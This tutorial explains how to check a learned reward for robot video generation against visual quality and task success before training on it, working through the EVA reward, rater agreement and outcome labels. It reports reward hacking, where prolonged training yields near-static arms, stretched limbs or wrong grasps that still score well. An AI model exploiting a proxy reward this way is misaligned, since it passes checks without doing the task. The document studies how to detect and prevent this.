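# Checking a learned reward against visual quality and task success before optimising on it

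## What a learned reward is and what must be checked before training on it

In reinforcement learning, a system improves by trial and error. A reward function scores each attempt, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. Robot engineers long wrote these functions by hand, one for each task. *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives a typical example in which a robot places a bowl on a plate. The function measures the remaining distance and adds a success condition, which is met when the bowl rests on the plate and the gripper is open. A learned reward replaces the handwritten function with a trained model. The model takes in images or video of the attempt, usually with the instruction, and returns a score, so it can score attempts at tasks for which nobody has written a reward function. The survey by Liang and colleagues covers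 114 such methods.

An engineer can read a handwritten rule line by line, but can only learn what raises a trained model's score by experimenting, preferably before training on that score. One simulation run in *Aligning Video World Models with Executable Robot Actions via Inverse Dynamics Rewards* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) took about six days on eight GPUs.

### A cup, a plate and a score

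For example, a robot arm at a table might have a camera and the instruction "put the cup on the plate". A policy is the model that turns the camera image and the instruction into movements. A rollout is one attempt at the task, from start to end. The initial policy is the policy before it is trained on the reward. Checking the reward begins with the initial policy's rollouts, because training will begin with them too.

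Some robots plan by generating video. A world model, which predicts future observations, takes the current camera image and the instruction and generates a short video of the arm carrying the cup to the plate. The video contains no motor commands, so a second model, the inverse dynamics model (IDM), infers them. Wang and colleagues trained their IDM on recorded demonstrations that included both the frames and the true commands. It takes a short window of frames around each moment and outputs the joint positions for that moment. The robot then carries out the inferred commands. Here the video generator serves as the initial policy, and "rollout" covers both the generated video and the executed attempt.

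The reward scores a rollout after it has been generated. *No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "verifier" for anything that maps a context (the observations, the goal, perhaps an instruction) and a candidate behaviour to a score, including human raters and handwritten rules. A learned reward is a verifier in which a trained model supplies at least part of the judgment.

The target in this example is for the cup to be physically standing on the plate after the arm lets go. The score is a number, say 0.83, that a model computes from pixels or from inferred commands, and training uses only this number. A learned reward is useful largely because it spares the robot from executing thousands of training rollouts, but without those executions, there are no real outcomes to correct the score when it is wrong.

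### How a score changes the policy

Wang and colleagues train their video generator by comparing a group of rollouts for each starting image and instruction.

1. Sample a group of rollouts. Wang and colleagues sample eight.
2. Score each one, which gives rewards R₁ to R₈.
3. Compute each rollout's group-relative advantage, Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − μ) / σ, where μ is the mean of the group's rewards and σ their standard deviation. A tiny constant added to σ prevents division by zero.
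4. Adjust the generator so that rollouts with a positive advantage become more probable and rollouts with a negative advantage less probable.

Suppose the eight cup videos score 0.9, 0.8, 0.6, 0.5, 0.5, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1. The mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is about 0.255, so the best video has an advantage of 1.57, the worst has −1.57, and the two that scored 0.5 have 0.

Adding a constant to every reward, or multiplying them all by ten, doesn't change the advantages, so training depends on the order and relative spacing of scores within one group. A reward could look accurate over a pooled test set because it scores easy tasks high and hard ones low, and still order the eight cup videos at random. If the same eight scores were a hundred times closer together, the advantages would hardly change, so noise in the reward would affect training as much as a real difference. Even if all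 eight videos fail, the one with the highest score still gets a positive advantage.

Most such training includes a Kullback–Leibler (KL) penalty, which subtracts from the objective a multiple of the distance between the generator in training and a fixed reference copy, usually the generator as it was at the start of this training. The distance is the average of log[π(V) / π_ref(V)] over rollouts V from the generator in training, where π(V) and π_ref(V) are the probabilities that the generator and the reference assign to V. It is zero when the two models agree everywhere. A kind of video that has become ten times as probable as it was under the reference contributes log 10, or about 2.3, each time it appears. The penalty discourages the generator from moving far from the reference, but it doesn't depend on whether the reward is right, so it can slow optimisation towards a bad reward but can't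 correct that reward.

Best-of-n uses the score without training anything. It draws n rollouts and keeps only the one with the highest score. Wang and colleagues tried it with four candidates per planning round. Raising n increases the optimisation pressure, meaning how strongly the score changes which rollouts occur. Suppose a fault in the reward gives one rollout in a hundred an undeserved top score. Best-of-4 will pick one of these rollouts about 4% of the time (1 − 0.99⁴) and best-of-64 about 47% of the time, although the reward's error rate on ordinary rollouts is 1% in both cases.

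### Visual quality and task success are two targets

A generated video can be good in two senses. It can be free of artifacts, that is, visible defects such as a deforming arm or a jump between frames. And it can yield commands that complete the task. The two come apart in both directions:

| | The robot completes the task | The robot fails |
|---|---|---|
| **The video looks right** | The arm moves steadily, grips the cup and sets it on the plate, and the real arm does the same | The cup rises although the fingers barely touch it, and the real gripper lifts nothing |
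| **The video looks wrong** | The tabletop flickers, but the arm's motion is sound and the cup reaches the plate | The forearm stretches to reach the plate, and the real arm stops short |

Published examples of videos that look right but fail are easy to find. The benchmark *RoboWM-Bench* (2026) converts generated videos into robot actions and runs them in simulation. In one "Put on Plate" video from the commercial generator Wan 2.6, the object rises even though the fingers touch it without forming a stable grasp, and the simulated robot fails. Wan 2.6 was the strongest model overall in the study, yet only 20% of its robot videos for this task led to success. PAI-Bench, an existing benchmark of perceptual plausibility, gave all the models nearly saturated scores on the same videos.

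*RoboWM-Bench* also documents videos that look wrong and fail the task. When the generated arm is distorted, the gripper may appear to reach the target, but the joint positions inferred from the frames put the real gripper somewhere else.

There is less evidence that a video can look wrong and still lead a robot to complete its task. The closest comes from *WorldArena* (Shang, Li and colleagues, 2026), which compared 14 world models. Genie Envisioner had the lowest image quality, 0.23 compared with 0.39 for Wan 2.2, but did almost as well as a planner. It completed 10% and 20% of attempts on two tasks, while Wan 2.2 completed 12% and 20%. This compares whole models, and both rarely succeeded, so it doesn't show that any particular bad-looking video led to success. Such videos are still plausible, because a defect in the background need not affect the commands that an IDM infers from the arm.

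Across models, visual quality and task success are only loosely related. Shang and colleagues averaged 16 measures of video quality into one score and found a correlation of 0.825 with human ratings but only 0.360 with success in action planning. The second figure is rough because they ran only six of the models as planners, but other benchmarks support the same conclusion. *WorldArena 2.0* (2026) reports that two specialised robot models beat the best-looking commercial generators by more than a factor of three on arm-trajectory accuracy. *World-in-World* (2025) finds that controllability, roughly how faithfully the video follows commands, matters more for task success than visual quality does.

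Human raters can judge whether a video shows the task succeeding, but their ratings don't establish whether the robot completes it. Wang and colleagues' raters mark a video "perfect" only if it shows the completed task and meets other criteria, and a separate experiment measures whether the robot completes the task.

This matters for the check because most rollouts may fall into the two cases where looks and success agree. Suppose that of 100 videos, 45 look right and work, 45 look wrong and fail, five look right but fail, and five look wrong but work. A reward that measured looks perfectly and ignored the task would match the execution outcome on 90 of them, so only the other ten can distinguish it from a reward that measures task success.

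### Scores of the same form can mean different things

Even when the target is task success, a score of 0.8 is ambiguous. It could mean that there is an 80% chance the cup is on the plate, or that the task is 80% complete. Liang and colleagues sort reward models into five families by what the model's direct output represents. The last column of the table covers a hypothetical case in which the cup reaches the plate and the arm then knocks it off.

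| Family | Question | Possible output for the cup | Once the cup has fallen off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Is the task done, or will it fail? | Probability of success | Should be low |
| Absolute Progress | How far along is it? | 80% complete | Should drop |
| Relative | Which is better? | Rollout A over rollout B | Should favour the moment before the fall |
| Temporal Value | Which stage is it in, and how well is it going? | Four seconds left, or an expected return | Depends on what is likely to happen next |
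| Hybrid | What happened, and on what evidence? | Success, progress and a diagnosis together | Needs a separate test for each part |

The fourth row is the most likely to mislead. An expected return is the total reward that a given policy is expected to collect from this point on, usually with later reward counting for less. If the policy nearly always picks up a fallen cup, the expected return can rightly stay high after the fall, whereas a progress score should drop. Some rewards fit none of the five families neatly. For example, the reward that Wang and colleagues use measures whether the inferred motion is smooth and within the robot's limits, whatever the task.

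A test therefore needs a stated claim. For the cup, the claim might be that, among videos the initial policy generates from the same starting image, those with higher scores succeed more often when a simulator executes their commands. This specifies the rollouts, the comparison, the target and the source of the reference labels, which are the judgments used to check the score. Changing any of these changes the claim. For instance, a score that predicts success in simulation may not predict success on hardware, since *WorldArena 2.0* found only a weak association between the two.

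The claim should also state the reward's intended use. Wan and colleagues argue that average accuracy can be enough for filtering a fixed set of recordings or ranking policies, because nobody produced those candidates by searching for a high score. A training reward must meet the stricter condition that the search cannot reach and exploit any region where the scores are wrong.

### Agreement, and agreement for the right reason

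Psychologists who design tests distinguish two kinds of validity that also apply to rewards. Criterion validity is agreement with an accepted reference. If rollouts that succeed on the robot reliably score higher than rollouts that fail, the reward has criterion validity for success on those rollouts. Construct validity means that the score measures the intended property. As Liang and colleagues put it, the score must "rise for the right reason".

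A reward can put the frames of successful recordings in the right order without measuring progress on the task. In those recordings, the cup task gets closer to completion as time passes, so a reward that counted seconds and ignored the video would order the frames correctly. It would also keep rising if the arm waved over the table and never touched the cup. Liang and colleagues describe a robot that sweeps a rag across a table and leaves the stain where it was; a score that follows motion, elapsed time or resemblance to successful videos still goes up.

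The remedy is to look for contrast cases, which are rollouts that share a cue with success but do not deserve the credit. Natural test sets contain few of them, so Liang and colleagues built a benchmark, RRM-Bench-1K, around them. Conversely, a reward may respond to the right thing but agree poorly with the reference, for example because the arm hides the plate from the camera.

A score that responds to a cue instead of its intended target is often good enough for discarding bad recordings, as long as the cue and target occur together in those recordings. Training on the score can break that correlation, because if motion alone raises the score, the policy can learn to produce motion alone. The score then no longer matches the target as it did for the initial policy.

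### The order of work

The work goes from cheap tests to expensive ones, and a bad result at any step can end it early.

1. State the claim, including the target, the kind of rollout and the intended use.
2. Collect rollouts from the initial policy and label them, with separate labels for visible artifacts and for execution outcomes.
3. Compare the scores of the groups, within each task, and measure how often score and label agree. This tests criterion validity.
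4. Test contrast cases, together with trivial scorers such as the clock. This tests construct validity.
5. Apply limited optimisation, such as best-of-n with a small n or a short training run, and label the rollouts that come out of it afresh.
6. Decide which use the evidence supports. Liang and colleagues put full policy optimisation last, after candidate selection, rejection of known bad behaviour and controlled updates, because it places the most pressure on the reward.

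## A complete example: a reward for generated robot video

Wang and colleagues' method, Executable Video Alignment (EVA), trains a video generator on a reward computed from robot commands. Their paper covers the design of the reward, a check of its scores, and the failures that appeared when training went on too long. The results below come from the paper's third version. An earlier version used different simulation trials and made stronger claims for the reward.

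The method addresses a fault in planning by video that Wang and colleagues call the executability gap. When a generated arm deforms or jumps between frames, the IDM turns the defect into sudden joint movements or jitter. Even when the video looks fine, the commands can break the robot's motion limits. The method therefore also uses the planner's IDM to judge each video by the commands it implies.

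### The reward formula

Wang and colleagues wrote the formula by hand. The only trained part of the reward is the IDM that supplies the formula's inputs, and they freeze it before training the generator. The formula therefore shows which commands will score well, but not which commands the IDM will infer from a strange-looking video.

The calculation has four steps.

1. The IDM infers a joint-position command qₜ for each moment t of the video. The moments are Δt = 1/16 of a second apart.
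2. Differences between neighbouring commands give the velocity vₜ = (qₜ₊₁ − qₜ) / Δt, the acceleration aₜ = (vₜ₊₁ − vₜ) / Δt and the jerk jₜ = (aₜ₊₁ − aₜ) / Δt. Jerk is the rate at which acceleration changes, and abrupt motion makes it large.
3. Four penalties follow. P_a and P_j apply to acceleration and jerk of any size. P_vel and P_acc apply only to the excess over the robot's limits: they average max(|v| − v_max, 0)² and max(|a| − a_max, 0)² over time, after summing over the joints.
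4. The reward is R = −(λ_j P_j + λ_a P_a + λ_vel P_vel + λ_acc P_acc), where the λs are fixed weights that are never negative.

P_a and P_j use the Huber function, which equals ½x² when |x| is at most a threshold δ and δ(|x| − ½δ) when |x| is larger. Because the function grows only linearly above δ, it limits how much a single extreme frame can affect a video's score.

The highest possible reward is zero. No term refers to the cup, the plate or the instruction. A practical reason is that EVA's generator receives only images and an instruction, so there are no correct commands to compare with those an IDM recovers from the video. RLIR, an earlier method that Wang and colleagues discuss, can make this comparison because its generator receives robot commands as input. It rewards the generator when an IDM recovers those commands from the video.

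### One joint over four frames

The table works through the formula for a single joint.

| Motion | Positions (rad) | Velocity (rad/s) | Acceleration (rad/s²) | Jerk (rad/s³) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 0, 0.02, 0.04, 0.06 | 0.32, 0.32, 0.32 | 0, 0 | 0 |
| With a jump | 0, 0.02, 0.12, 0.14 | 0.32, 1.6, 0.32 | 20.48, −20.48 | −655.36 |
| None | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |
| Starting from rest | 0, 0, 0.02, 0.04 | 0, 0.32, 0.32 | 5.12, 0 | −81.92 |

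If both Huber thresholds are 1, a value chosen only for illustration, the jump's penalty is 19.98 in the acceleration term and 654.86 in the jerk term. With a plain ½x² penalty, these would be about 210 and 215,000.

The jump may not break any speed limit. The joints of the AgileX arms in the real-robot experiments have top speeds of 180 to 225 degrees per second. Even the lowest of these, 3.14 rad/s, is about twice the highest speed in the table, and a joint would have to turn more than 11 degrees between two frames to exceed it. The jump may still break the acceleration limit, but Wang and colleagues don't state the limit they used in simulation. With a limit of 10 rad/s², the excess would be 10.48 and the penalty about 110.

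Steady motion and no motion both get the maximum reward of zero. But an arm at rest has to accelerate to reach steady motion, and the last row of the table shows that even a gentle start lowers the reward. Stopping at the plate lowers it too, and so does closing the fingers on the cup if the penalty includes the gripper command along with the joints, as the paper's description suggests. An arm that begins at rest can therefore get the maximum only by staying still. In a group of eight cup videos, one in which nothing moves would receive the highest advantage.

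### How far to trust the IDM

The reward is sensitive to decoding errors. If the joint is motionless but the IDM misreads one frame by 0.05 rad, just under three degrees, the same arithmetic gives a peak acceleration of 25.6 rad/s² and a peak jerk of 614 rad/s³, about as much as the jump in the table produces.

In the earlier version, Wang and colleagues report that 98.6% of the IDM's predictions fall within 0.05 rad of the true command. That accuracy is enough for most tasks, since the robot succeeded 89.5% of the time when they ran commands inferred from recorded videos of real demonstrations in simulation. But this accuracy doesn't establish that the jerk values are sound, because an error within 0.05 rad can still produce a large penalty. The IDM reads overlapping windows of frames, so its errors at neighbouring moments are probably similar and partly cancel when jerk is calculated, but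 scoring each prediction separately can't confirm this.

An ablation of the IDM shows that command accuracy and task success are only loosely connected. The original design includes a spatial softmax, a layer that outputs where in the image each visual feature appears. When this was replaced with a simpler layer that averages over the whole image and discards location, just 77.4% of predictions fell within the tolerance, but success fell only to 84.3%.

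The 89.5% was measured on recordings of a real, rigid arm. During training the IDM has to interpret generated arms, some of them stretched or melting, and its accuracy on recordings is weak evidence of what it will infer from those. The earlier version nevertheless treats the 89.5% as proof that the IDM is "exceptionally trustworthy" and therefore fit to supply the reward.

### Comparing scores with artifacts and outcomes

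Wang and colleagues checked the reward on generated videos with two comparisons, each covering 60 rollouts across three tasks. In the first, they compared ten rollouts per task with visible defects in the arm and ten without. In the second, they ran the inferred commands in simulation and compared ten rollouts per task that succeeded and ten that failed.

The clean videos generally scored higher than those with artifacts, and the successful rollouts generally scored higher than the failed ones. With ten rollouts in each group, the size of any difference has a wide margin of error, but the direction is as expected from the formula. The comparisons also kept the tasks separate, as training does.

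In the second comparison, the same IDM supplies both the commands used to compute the score and the commands the simulator executes. An IDM error on a frame lowers the score and may also make the robot fail. Some of the agreement between score and outcome could therefore come from IDM errors, even when the videos are flawless.

Wang, Liu and colleagues describe these comparisons differently across versions of *EVA*. In the earlier version, under the heading "Reward Validity", they conclude that the reward correlates positively with executability. On the project's web page, they make the stronger claim that the reward is "predictive of downstream execution success". In the third version, they refer to "reward diagnostics" and call smoothness and limit violations "a surrogate for downstream execution". They don't present the reward there as a measure of task completion, and they note that the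 feedback doesn't directly supervise what the task means or how objects interact. This third reading is more defensible, because 60 rollouts can't show that the link between score and outcome will still hold after training.

### What training changed

The main test compares the generator before and after training on the reward, with the same IDM decoding the commands. For visual quality, raters judged anonymised, shuffled videos for 210 new pairs of starting image and instruction. The pairs covered 21 tasks, with ten pairs each, from RoboTwin, a simulated benchmark for two-armed robots. For execution, Wang and colleagues ran 50 attempts at each task.

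| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Kinematic plausibility (the arm stays intact and moves continuously) | 70.5% | 91.4% |
| Interaction plausibility (contact and object motion look right) | 83.3% | 86.2% |
| Instruction following | 90.5% | 89.5% |
| "Perfect" (all three, and the video shows the task completed) | 68.1% | 83.8% |
| Mean execution success in RoboTwin | 45.81% | 52.29% |

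Out of 210 videos, 44 more passed on kinematics, six more passed on interaction and two fewer followed the instruction. The last two changes are small enough to be chance. The large gain was in kinematics, the only property the formula addresses, which is good evidence that the reward acts on arm motion as intended.

Execution success rose by much less than visual quality did. The robot completed about 68 more attempts out of 1,050, and success improved on 18 of the 21 tasks. The share of "perfect" videos was 22 points higher than the success rate before training and more than 31 points higher afterwards. This comparison is rough, because the two figures come from different trials and the robot replans after each stretch of video during execution, but it suggests that much of the visual improvement did not carry over into completed tasks. Part of the remaining shortfall comes from the IDM,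 whose commands fail about one time in ten even when it is given real recordings.

An average gain can also hide a loss on one task. On Stamp Seal, successes fell from 13 in 50 to 8 in 50, though chance could easily account for a drop of that size. In the earlier version, which ran 20 attempts per task in randomised scenes, successes on this task also fell, from five to four, while the average rose from 46.2% to 52.6%. Neither result proves that training harmed performance on the task, but a user who cared mainly about stamping would have no reason to adopt the trained generator.

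Success also rose outside RoboTwin, by 6.5 to 7.5 points on three sets of tasks from LIBERO, another simulated benchmark. The earlier version reports that success on a real two-armed robot rose from 52% to 64% on five tasks that were in the training data and from 42% to 60% on five that were not, with 20 attempts at each task.

Training might have produced these gains by teaching the generator to make videos that this particular IDM decodes smoothly, whatever the arm in the video does. Wang and colleagues tested this by decoding the videos with a second IDM that had never supplied the reward. Success still rose by 6.2 points, close to the 6.48-point gain with the original IDM. The improvement therefore doesn't depend on how one particular IDM decodes video, although two IDMs trained on similar demonstrations could make some of the same errors.

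The videos also became more useful as training data. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned π0.5, a policy that maps images and instructions directly to actions, on generated videos paired with their inferred commands. Across three tasks, π0.5 succeeded in 54.3% of attempts when fine-tuned on pairs from the untrained generator and 63.7% when fine-tuned on the same number of pairs from the trained one.

As a control, they also used the reward to select the best of four generated videos on three tasks. They prefer to train the generator mainly because training happens only once, while selection requires generating four videos in every planning round.

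### High-scoring failures and the stopping rule

In the early and middle stages of training, a rising reward generally went with more plausible motion and more successful execution. With prolonged training, Wang and colleagues found that this link could break down. They describe three kinds of failure that scored well:

- The arm moves smoothly but handles the object wrongly.
- The segments of the arm take on unrealistic lengths.
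- The robot stays almost still and never does the task.

They attribute all three failures to the reward's focus on smooth, feasible motion and its lack of a term for completing the task. The failures appeared even though the training objective included a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.004.

Their remedy was to stop early. They saved copies of the generator during training and chose among them by the quality of validation videos and by success in execution, without using the reward. EVA therefore still needs some executions to find when the reward stops being useful. Choosing the copy with the best measured success also favours a copy that was lucky in those trials, so the final success rate has to be measured in new trials.

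### Which failures the two comparisons could have exposed

Wrong contact was the easiest of the three to anticipate. The earlier version lists it with implausible arm motion and pursuit of the wrong goal as the three common kinds of failure in video generators not trained on the reward. Before training, 35 of the 210 rated videos failed on interaction. The comparison by artifacts couldn't have exposed the problem, because it sorted videos by defects in the arm. A video with an intact arm and an impossible grasp would count as clean, so its high score would look correct.

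The comparison by outcome could have exposed it. A smooth but failed grasp would appear as a high score among the failures, and with contact errors this common, the 30 failed rollouts probably included some. But if most of the other failures involved jitter, the failed group would still score lower overall, and a reader looking only at the difference between groups would conclude that the reward works. Watching the highest-scoring failures one by one would have been more informative.

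Unrealistic arm lengths are a defect in the arm, so the comparison by artifacts covers them. On the project page, Wang and colleagues argue that the reward stays informative under severe artifacts because these typically produce unstable or out-of-range commands. That holds for an arm that snaps from one shape to another, but it may not hold for a forearm that lengthens gradually, because the IDM outputs joint positions, which can't represent a change in length. If the inferred positions change smoothly, the video scores well. Ten videos with artifacts per task could have revealed this only if some showed gradual stretching and someone looked at those separately from the videos with sudden deformations.

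Near-static video is the failure that the two comparisons were least likely to catch. A still arm has no visible defect, so in the comparison by artifacts it would be in the clean group and raise that group's scores. In the comparison by outcome it would be a failure with a nearly perfect score, but such videos were rare until training made them common. Raters judged that 90.5% of the untrained generator's videos followed the instruction, so fewer than one in ten could have been static. About 54% of its executions failed. Even if every video that ignored the instruction had been static, a sample of ten failures drawn before training would have contained about two static videos on average, and the true number was probably much lower.

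The formula alone is enough to predict this failure, as the third row of the worked example shows. It is also easy to test for directly, by repeating the first frame for the length of a video and scoring the result. Identical frames give identical commands, so EVA's reward would be exactly zero, the best possible score. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Motion-Aware Reward Modeling for Instruction-Guided Video Editing*, ran a graded version of this test on edited videos, repeating frames over longer and longer stretches until the clip froze. One reward, which combined measures of appearance and of consistency over time, scored a copy with less motion above the original in 97% of cases.

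A designer who finds the problem before optimising can change the reward. *PAVXploreRL* (2026) describes a reward that compares a world model's video with a second model's prediction. This reward tended to favour static but clean-looking videos. The fix was to also compare the video with the prediction for a robot that receives only zero commands, and to subtract a fraction of that second score from the first. A video that matches what would happen if the robot did nothing therefore scores lower.

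## Collecting rollouts and labelling their visual quality and outcomes

Wang and colleagues sorted rollouts by visible artifacts in one comparison and by execution outcome in the other. A reference set of labelled rollouts is more useful if each rollout is labelled for both visual quality and outcome, because a tester can then find the videos that look right but fail and check how the reward scores them.

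### Choosing the rollouts

The rollouts should come from the initial policy, because a reward's accuracy depends on the kind of rollout it scores. Wan and colleagues cite GE-Sim 2.0, a world-model simulator for robots, whose developers tested one learned verifier on generated and recorded video of the same tasks. Its accuracy differed by eight points between the two, which the developers attributed to artifacts in the generated video. Testing only on recordings would have given the wrong accuracy for a reward meant for generated video.

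The reward's training data must not include these rollouts or closely related ones. Videos generated from the same starting image share the table, the lighting and the position of the cup, so all rollouts from one starting image should go in either the training set or the evaluation set, not both.

Every task in the planned training run needs its own rollouts, and each starting image should have several because training compares scores among rollouts from the same image. But these rollouts aren't independent. A reflection on the plate may mislead the reward in all eight videos from one image, so 40 rollouts from five images provide less evidence than 40 from 40 images. Wan and colleagues ask for every reported rate to include the number of independent rollouts behind it.

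A tester can label whatever the policy produces (natural sampling) or collect equal numbers of successes and failures (balanced groups). Natural sampling preserves the true proportions but may yield very few rollouts of one kind. A policy that succeeds 5% of the time needs about 200 attempts to produce ten successes. Wang and colleagues used balanced groups, with ten successes and ten failures per task. This makes better use of labelling effort but distorts any figure that depends on the success rate.

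For example, suppose a reward gives a passing score to 90% of successes and 20% of failures. In a set with equal numbers of successes and failures, 82% of the passing rollouts are successes. If the policy succeeds only 10% of the time, 33% of its passing rollouts are successes, because it fails nine times as often as it succeeds.

A practical compromise is to label a random sample first, which gives the natural proportions, and then add rollouts to the smaller group. The added rollouts should be chosen at random from that group, because picking the clearest artifacts or the most obvious failures gives the reward easier cases than it will score in training. Rare failures need an even larger sample. It takes about 150 independent rollouts to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one example of a failure that occurs 2% of the time.

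### Real failures and synthetic ones

*Data Pyramid for Embodied Manipulation* (2026), a survey of robot datasets, finds that most contain mostly successful expert demonstrations, and that their creators often discard failed and near-failed attempts or label them only coarsely. Developers therefore make synthetic failures from successful videos. Liang and colleagues describe three common methods, which the table applies to the cup task.

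| Method | Synthetic failure | Real failure it doesn't resemble |
|---|---|---|
| Reversing the video | The cup rises from the plate and travels back to its starting place | The cup slips from the gripper and falls |
| Clipping the video | The video ends with the cup in mid-air | The arm finishes its motion and misses the plate |
| Changing the instruction | The cup reaches the plate, but the instruction now asks for a spoon | The instruction is right, but the cup lands beside the plate |

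A reward can reject all the synthetic failures and still accept real ones. Reversed video, for instance, contains motion that never occurs in real failures, and a reward may learn to recognise that motion. Liang and colleagues raise the same concern about failures made by perturbing a robot's actions in simulation, since a model can learn to recognise traces of the perturbation instead of the failure. Synthetic failures are still useful as extra tests with a known answer, but their results should be kept separate from those on real failures.

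In *Position*, Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026) make the most direct case for using real failures. They argue that reliable robot reward models need "bad" data, meaning failed, clumsy and even hazardous behaviour. They tested three reward models on recordings from RoboArena, a benchmark in which people run several hidden policies on the same real-robot task and score each attempt from 0 to 100. ReWiND is trained to output the fraction of the video elapsed for successful demonstrations and zero for synthetic failures. GVL uses a general vision-language model (here GPT-5) to judge the frames. Dopamine is a vision-language model fine-tuned on automatically constructed progress labels.

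Tian and colleagues took every pair of attempts at the same task with different human scores and checked whether each reward model ranked the two attempts in the same order as the human scores. Guessing would be right half the time. The three models were right on 72% to 77% of pairs for picking up and placing objects, but only 52% to 62% for using tools. In one example, the researchers' own robot was instructed to lift a lid and put it on the table without hitting a bowl. All three rewards kept rising even though the lid hit the bowl.

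These results show that the models miss failures that people notice. They don't establish that the lack of failure data is the cause, because tool use is also harder to judge from video for other reasons. Tian and colleagues therefore tried adding failure data to GVL's prompt:

- Written descriptions of common failures made little difference.
- Descriptions with videos of real failures improved accuracy by about 8% on simple tasks such as picking and pushing.
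- Descriptions, videos and moment-by-moment reward values for the failed attempt improved it by about 10% even on pouring and tool use.

The experiment supports the position, but it involved only one of the three reward models. The failure examples also came from the same tasks as the test, so the gain may be smaller on tasks without recorded failures.

Tian and colleagues also answer the objection that more data can't help because cameras don't capture force or touch. They reply that the human evaluators could judge these attempts without such signals. Another objection is that a reward model could output an uncertainty estimate, which would make collecting failures unnecessary. They reply that it is extremely hard to calibrate how often a reward accepts failures using only successful data. The same problem applies to a reference set, because a tester can't measure false acceptance without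 failures in it. Tian and colleagues mainly want laboratories to keep the failures that already occur during debugging and routine operation, not to cause accidents on purpose.

### Labelling visual quality

Human labels need a rubric, a written set of criteria with examples of what passes. Each criterion should have its own label. For the cup videos, a rater could record whether the arm keeps its shape, whether it moves without jumps, whether its contact with the cup looks physically possible, whether the motion follows the instruction, and whether the cup appears to end up on the plate. Wang and colleagues' rubric has a similar structure.

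The check requires separate labels for visual quality and task success, which a single overall grade doesn't provide. In Wan and colleagues' GigaWorld-1, a project on world models for evaluating robot policies, raters give each generated rollout one of four grades covering both task success and video fidelity. That may suit the project's purpose, but a low grade doesn't show whether the video was defective or the task failed. Shang and colleagues instead had 70 annotators rate 3,500 videos from 1 to 5 separately on overall quality, instruction following and physical plausibility. In a second exercise, annotators chose the better of two videos that different models had made from the same prompt.

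Tasks with several steps need more detailed labels. Liang and colleagues first wrote down what earns credit in each task, and whether the robot loses that credit if it undoes what it achieved. Annotators then watched each recording frame by frame and marked when the robot completed a step, tried one and failed, or lost one it had completed. A program turned these events into a score over time. Annotators therefore don't have to make up a percentage for every frame, and nobody has to watch the videos again if the rule for credit changes.

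The rubric should also let raters answer "cannot tell". Liang and colleagues use separate labels for whether a condition holds and whether a given camera shows enough to judge it. More than a third of their single-camera views gave partial or insufficient evidence. If raters have to guess in those cases, their guesses will look as certain as the other labels.

A short description of what went wrong in each failed rollout is worth the extra time. *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* (2024), a guide to evaluating robot policies, recommends reporting the kinds of failure, their frequency and examples of each. In its example, which compares six policies trained on the same data to manipulate a bowl, one policy missed the bowl nine times as it approached, while three others never did. A success rate alone doesn't show this difference. With these descriptions in a reference set, a tester can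 check whether the reward detects jitter but not bad grasps.

### Blinding and agreement between raters

Raters should see the videos in random order, without the model's name, the training stage, the reward's score or the execution outcome. A rater who knows that a video failed on the robot may look harder for defects, and the visual quality and outcome labels will then agree more than they should.

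At least two people should label a shared portion of the set independently. Suppose two raters each mark 100 cup videos as clean or as containing an artifact:

| | Rater B: artifact | Rater B: clean | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Rater A: artifact** | 30 | 10 | 40 |
| **Rater A: clean** | 5 | 55 | 60 |
| **Total** | 35 | 65 | 100 |

They agree on 85 videos, but some of that agreement would occur by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

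κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement, 0.85, and p_e is the agreement expected if each rater kept the same totals but assigned the labels at random. Both would then label 0.40 × 0.35 = 0.14 of the videos "artifact" and 0.60 × 0.65 = 0.39 "clean", so p_e is 0.53. Kappa is 0.32 / 0.47 = 0.68, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

Kappa matters most when one label is rare. If two raters each find artifacts in six of 100 videos, but both flag only two of the same videos, they agree on 92. Yet kappa is only 0.29, because nearly all of their agreement is on obviously clean videos.

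Krippendorff's alpha is more convenient when there are more than two raters, some ratings are missing, or the scale runs from 1 to 5. It is 1 − D_o / D_e, where D_o is the observed disagreement and D_e is the disagreement expected by chance. On an ordered scale, it can treat ratings of 4 and 5 as a smaller disagreement than ratings of 1 and 5.

Low agreement often means that a criterion is unclear, and the raters can discuss and rewrite it before they label the full set. Even when raters agree, their labels can be wrong. If the arm hides the plate, for example, all three raters may assume that the cup landed on it. Wan and colleagues note that studies usually treat human judgment as the reference and report how well a verifier agrees with it, but report the human error rate much less often.

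### How label noise limits the correlation

Errors in the labels lower the correlation that a reward can reach, even if the reward is perfect. The attenuation formula gives the size of the effect:

r_observed = r_true × √(ρ_score × ρ_label)

The true correlation, r_true, is the correlation that error-free measurements would give. The reliabilities ρ_score and ρ_label range from 0 for pure noise to 1 for no random error. A reward that always returns the same score for the same video has a ρ_score of 1. A common estimate of ρ_label is the correlation between the labels of two equally accurate raters whose errors are independent.

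In the table above, with artifacts coded as 1 and clean videos as 0, that correlation is 0.685. Even a perfect reward could therefore have a correlation of at most √0.685, or 0.83, with one rater's labels. A reward with a true correlation of 0.70 would have a measured correlation of only 0.58. Averaging the labels of three equally good raters raises the reliability to 0.87 and the maximum correlation to 0.93, so some apparent faults in a reward disappear when more people label the videos.

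The formula assumes that the reward's errors are unrelated to the raters' errors. If raters tend to overlook bad contact when the motion is smooth, and the reward is also higher for smooth motion, the shared error raises the correlation and can push it above the ceiling. Adding raters who make the same mistake won't correct this.

### Sources of outcome labels

Labels for execution outcomes come from four main sources.

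| Source | How it produces the label | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator state | A rule checks where the objects are after the simulated attempt | The rule is incomplete, or simulated contact differs from real contact |
| Real execution | The robot carries out the commands and a person or sensor records the result | Results vary between attempts, and the starting scene may not match |
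| A person watching | A rater decides whether the video shows success | The view hides the decisive moment, or the video shows something impossible |
| A world model's prediction | A model predicts what the commands would do, and a person or another model judges the prediction | The model predicts success where the robot would fail |

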